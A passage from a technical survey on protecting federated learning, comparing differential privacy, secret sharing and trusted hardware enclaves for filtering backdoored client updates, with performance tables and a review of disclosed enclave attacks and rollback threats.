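Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the published model, including attackers who pool everything they know. To protect whole clients, the servers limit every update to a length B and add random noise with standard deviation zB to each coordinate of the sum. A larger z gives a stronger guarantee. After the servers divide by the number of clients n, the noise has a length of about

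zB√d / n

For z = 1 and ten million parameters, this is about half of B with 6,500 phones, but 45 times B with 71 participants and 790 times B with four hospitals. The average of the updates is never longer than B, so with four hospitals the noise would overwhelm it. Kerkouche and colleagues say this is why companies remain reluctant to use differential privacy, especially when only a few of them train together and want to hide everything about their data. Protecting individual patients instead of whole hospitals can take much less noise, but the model may still reveal facts about a hospital's patients as a group.

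The noise needed for the same guarantee grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds a client joins. A hospital that joins all 50 rounds needs about seven times as much noise as one that joins a single round. Google's phones took part only about twice on average.

Noise without a formal guarantee is harder to judge. Shrikanth and colleagues found that every noise level they tested stopped exact recovery of sentences, while limiting the size of gradients had no effect. But Kalikman and colleagues recovered text despite noise that had stopped the DAGER attack, so the failure of one attack doesn't show that the data is safe.

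Noise in the sum doesn't protect clients from a server that reads their updates first. Clients could add noise before sending, but to protect each update on its own, the noise would have to be about 3,000 times as long as B in the example with ten million parameters. A filter that measures distances would then detect almost nothing except noise. If the servers add the noise after filtering, the check still works, but the guarantee doesn't cover the distances or the list of rejected clients. Protecting those would require adding noise to the filter's results, which would make it more likely to accept malicious updates and reject honest ones.

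## Checking updates inside trusted hardware

A federation can hide updates with just one server if that server filters them inside trusted hardware. The updates stay encrypted until they reach a protected area, often called an enclave, where the filter works on readable numbers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has endorsed. This is called attestation.
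2. Each client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published filter.
3. The client agrees on a secret key with the program and sends its encrypted update.
4. The program decrypts the updates inside the enclave, filters and averages them, and releases only the new model.

The clients no longer need two operators who keep their shares apart, but they do have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

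### FLAME on a programmable chip

FLAIRS, a 2023 system by Li and colleagues, runs FLAME on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged for a particular task. Separate circuits compute the lengths and angles of the updates, cluster the clients, and clip and average the accepted updates. The published speed-ups compare FLAIRS with the version of FLAME that two servers run on secret shares:

| Model | Clients | Secret-shared FLAME (s) | FLAIRS (s) | Speed-up |
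|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 10 | 108.16 | 0.081 | 1,340 |
| Network traffic | 50 | 269.35 | 0.705 | 382 |
| Network traffic | 100 | 876.96 | 3.035 | 289 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 134.93 | 0.263 | 513 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 766.12 | 1.512 | 507 |

Most of the speed-up comes from computing on plaintext. Unprotected software took 2.6 seconds for 50 clients on CIFAR-10, so the chip was only about 1.7 times as fast as software that also worked on plaintext.

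The times also leave out the work the processor has to do before the chip can start, which is to decrypt every update and encrypt it again under a shared key. They cover only the chip's computation and the data transfer. Even the transfer time looks too short, because it is 12 milliseconds for both 10 and 50 clients on CIFAR-10, although 50 updates take up about 540 megabytes. Li and colleagues report no attack success rates, so the tests don't confirm that their simplified clustering stops the same backdoors as the original.

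### Linear time, quadratic work

Li and colleagues write that their design computes the cosine distances in linear instead of quadratic time by passing the updates through a chain of stages. With four updates A, B, C and D, the first stage keeps A and multiplies it by B, C and D as they pass. The second keeps B and multiplies it by C and D, and the third keeps C and multiplies it by D. The stages work in parallel, so all six products are ready soon after D has passed through.

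A fifth client would lengthen the wait by only one update, but the chip would need a fourth stage and have to compute four more products. The total work is still n(n−1)/2 comparisons. The time is linear only if the number of stages grows with the number of clients. A chip that runs out of room for stages has to read the remaining updates from memory again and send them through the same stages.

The measurements show the effect of this limit. On CIFAR-10, computing the cosine distances took 5.9 times as long with 50 clients as with 10, which is close to linear growth. On network traffic, computing the distances took 4.6 times as long with 100 clients as with 50, and the total time rose by a factor of 4.3. The number of client pairs rose about fourfold, so growth in this range was at least quadratic.

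The chip is also much slower at arithmetic than a graphics processor. In the largest CIFAR-10 test, it performed about five billion operations per second when computing cosine distances. At that rate, comparing 1,000 updates of 11 million parameters would take 34 minutes, while the graphics processor assumed earlier would need about a second. Comparing updates from the 71 participants of the brain-tumour study would take the chip ten seconds, compared with an estimated hour and a half for the secret-shared version. Li and colleagues expect m chips to be almost m times as fast as one, but they tested only one chip.

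### Processor enclaves with little memory

Enclaves on ordinary processors are older than FLAIRS, and the best known is Intel's SGX. *OLIVE* (2022) gives SGX's protected memory as 96 megabytes, enough for two ResNet-18 updates. When a program needs more, the processor has to encrypt data and move it to ordinary memory. In an early test unrelated to federated learning, *Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* (2017) found that a program using 213 megabytes ran 18 times slower inside an enclave than outside.

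OLIVE avoids this by processing clients in small groups and carrying the running total from one group to the next. That works for sums, but a pairwise filter also has to compare clients in different groups. The filter can instead load the same slice of every update. For 100 clients, a slice of 200,000 coordinates takes 80 megabytes, so 55 slices cover an 11-million-parameter model. The enclave then decrypts each number only once for the comparisons. *Voltran* (2024) describes *SEAR*, which also arranges its data around the memory limit to run a robust aggregation rule in SGX.

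Hashemi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML*, ran Multi-Krum's distance calculations in SGX and found that the time grew quadratically with the number of clients. They made the check more than six times as fast by sending masked updates to two unprotected graphics processors. For each update u, the enclave picks a random mask r and sends u + r to one processor and u − r to the other. Each computes its own squared distances, and the enclave adds the results for each pair:

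2‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² + 2‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²

For example, take updates of 3 and 5 with masks of 7 and 9. The first processor receives 10 and 14 and computes a squared distance of 16. The second receives −4 and −4 and computes a squared distance of 0. These add up to 16, which is twice the true squared distance of 4, plus 8 from the masks. The enclave chooses the masks so that this extra amount is the same for every pair, which leaves the order of Krum's scores unchanged.

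However, anyone who sees both masked versions can add them to get 2u. Hashemi and colleagues assume that the two graphics processors don't collude, but in their test both were in the same server. An operator who could read both processors' memory could recover every update, so the speed-up depends on trusting the operator, which trusted hardware was meant to make unnecessary.

### Protected virtual machines and graphics processors

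Newer hardware, mainly Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine instead of a single program, which gives filters far more memory and lets existing software run with few changes. Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds with one server and three clients, all on protected machines. TDX raised the training time from 70 to 78 minutes, or 86 with encrypted connections. In earlier tests on older machines, SGX and the software needed to run programs inside it raised the time from 121 to 216 minutes.

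These times mostly cover training, and Casella didn't test a backdoor filter. *Citadel* (2021) suggests that work that uses a lot of memory slows down more. SGX slowed its collaborative training system by up to 73%, and the slowdown grew with the size of the model and the number of enclaves. TDX has a larger protected memory, but clients have to trust the operating system and everything else that runs in the virtual machine.

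Graphics processors can now run in protected mode too. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud offers such machines, and that earlier tests with language models found that data transfer between the main and graphics processors was an important source of overhead. This overhead should matter less for a pairwise filter, which transfers each update only once. At an assumed four gigabytes per second, transferring 10,000 ResNet-18 updates to the graphics processor would take 110 seconds. The updates would take about six minutes to reach the server over a ten-gigabit connection, so the server could transfer them as they arrived. These figures are estimates, because the published tests of protected graphics processors cover language models rather than backdoor filters.

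Casella, Hashemi and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all report running times but no power measurements. Li and colleagues say that FPGAs use less power than general-purpose processors. FLAIRS almost certainly uses less energy than secret-shared FLAME, because it runs hundreds of times faster. It is only 1.7 times as fast as unprotected software, so whether it uses less energy than that software depends on the unreported power figures.

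### Systems already in use

Google uses protected machines for data from millions of phones. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a production system that runs on AMD and Intel hardware and collects statistics about how people use AI features. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, Google first deployed the underlying technique in Gboard and later used it in the Pixel phone's Recorder app.

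Gboard's newer training system uses the same components, but phones upload encrypted examples instead of updates. Daly and colleagues report that it collected 17.8 million uploads for a Japanese model in about six days and used all of them, while the older system reached 8.5 million phones in 38 days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. The experiments used as few as 14 machines, without graphics processors.

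Daly and colleagues' system can run any Python program, so it could include a backdoor filter, though they don't describe one. If each of the 14 machines sustained 10¹¹ operations per second, comparing every pair of 6,500 updates with ten million parameters would take about five minutes per round, or ten days over 3,000 rounds. That could be too slow, because the keys that decrypt the phones' data expire. In one example from the paper, the keys last 30 days, so six days of collection would leave 24 days for both training and filtering.

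Trusted hardware on the clients could make some checks unnecessary. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, in which a protected server can verify which program each client ran before accepting its update. A client then can't scale up its update or alter its training program, but it can still train on poisoned data.

Google has also begun to rely less on the hardware for privacy. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) adds a form of secure aggregation to the protected machines, so that each phone's data stays encrypted even inside the enclave. Someone who breaks into the hardware still can't read any one phone's contribution. But a backdoor filter couldn't read it either, so using this protection for model training would bring back the conflict between secure aggregation and checking each update.

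### Running the same round again

An enclave depends on the operator's software for storage and network traffic, so the operator can attack a filter inside it without breaking in. The operator can restart the enclave from an old saved state and withhold some of the clients' messages. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this exposes individual updates.

With plain averaging, two runs are enough to reveal one client's update. If three clients send 3, 5 and 10, the average is 6. Without the third client it is 4, and 3 × 6 − 2 × 4 gives the third client's 10.

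Krum releases one client's entire update, so the operator only has to find out who sent it. The operator reruns the round without one client at a time until the result changes, which suggests that the missing client sent the selected update. It then leaves that client out and repeats the search for the next selected update. Wu and colleagues put the maximum number of runs for k clients at (k − 1)!, a 63-digit number for 50 clients. But the searches happen one after another, so their runs should be added, not multiplied. For 50 clients, the total is at most 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275, which makes the attack far more practical than it would be with (k − 1)! runs.

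The operator can also decide which clients' updates reach the filter. When Wu and colleagues simulated a server that excluded clients with pictures of trucks, the model's accuracy on trucks fell to 12.5%, compared with 84% under their defence. An operator working with malicious clients could drop honest updates until the attackers had a majority, and FLAME would then accept the attackers' cluster.

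Wu and colleagues prevent both attacks with 2f + 1 protected servers, of which up to f may have malicious operators. The servers keep a shared record of each round, and the one that combines the updates must wait for confirmation from at least f + 1 servers. Training took about 2,350 seconds, compared with 1,210 on one protected server. Wu and colleagues stopped a version based on secret sharing among three servers after 2,097 seconds, when it had reached only 39% accuracy. With the smallest model (0.9 megabytes), secret sharing was slightly faster than their system.

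Other designs need only one server for the filter. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) uses randomly chosen clients to check that the server hasn't gone back to an earlier state. Takagi and Hasegawa say the chance of a forged state passing can be as low as one in 100 million. In Google's system, the key service records which results a program has already released. A program that released a model after round 200 and crashed in round 206 can restart from any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier.

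### Breaking into the hardware

Researchers have disclosed several attacks on the current generation of protected machines:

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Device attached to the memory | Attestation keys on Intel machines, other cryptographic keys on AMD machines |
| Battering RAM | Device attached to the memory | Secrets from protected memory |
| Fabricked | Control of the host's software (AMD) | Full access to protected memory, forged attestation |
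| BadFuse | Software only (AMD EPYC Milan) | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |
| TDXRay | Control of the host's software (Intel TDX) | Patterns of memory access |

An operator with stolen attestation keys can run a program that copies every update, while clients receive apparently valid proof that the published filter is running. The operator can also switch off the filter and let backdoors through.

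The two physical attacks work because the processor encrypts memory deterministically. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, and that fixing this requires new hardware. The equipment for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because the product isn't meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel doesn't intend to fix the problem either, according to SC Media. A guarded data centre makes such attacks harder for outsiders, but the company that runs it controls access to the machines.

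Software attacks don't need that access. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one such attack, Fabricked, in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that it succeeded every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes BadFuse, the last step in a chain of attacks that extracts the root secret.

Side channels reveal less, but they can still expose a filter's decisions. TDXRay lets a malicious cloud operator observe which parts of memory a protected machine uses. A pairwise comparison reads every coordinate of every update, whatever the values are, so its access pattern reveals little. But if the program then reads only the accepted updates to average them, the operator can tell which clients it rejected. The program can prevent this by reading all the updates and multiplying the rejected ones by zero. In its response, *TDXRay*, AMD says such attacks are outside its threat model and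 recommends programs whose timing doesn't depend on secret data.

Even the length of an encrypted message can reveal information about the user. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found that in an early version of Google's analytics software, a message was 190 or 217 bytes long depending on whether the user had an Android phone or an iPhone. They now add random padding. Model updates usually have a fixed length, so this leak matters less for a backdoor filter.

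### One manufacturer or two operators

Suppose, as in the earlier comparison, that an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over any one server. With secret sharing between two independent servers, the chance of exposure is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. With one server that uses an enclave, it is 5% multiplied by the chance that the attacker can then break into the enclave. Trusted hardware is therefore safer than two independent servers only if the enclave withstands more than 95% of such attackers. That is hard to assume if the machine is vulnerable to Fabricked or its operator is willing to attach a device to its memory.

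One flaw can affect every protected server from the same manufacturer, so adding more of them gives limited extra protection. Two operators could instead hold secret shares inside enclaves from different manufacturers, and an attacker would then have to take over both servers and break both kinds of hardware. But the servers would again have to filter updates in secret-shared form, which took secret-shared FLAME six hours for 100 clients and a large model.

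For a few hospitals with small models, secret sharing is fast enough that they don't need to depend on a chip manufacturer, provided they can find two independent operators. With thousands of phones, a full pairwise check on secret shares would take months per round. Trusted hardware can bring that down to minutes, but anyone who breaks into it can read every update.
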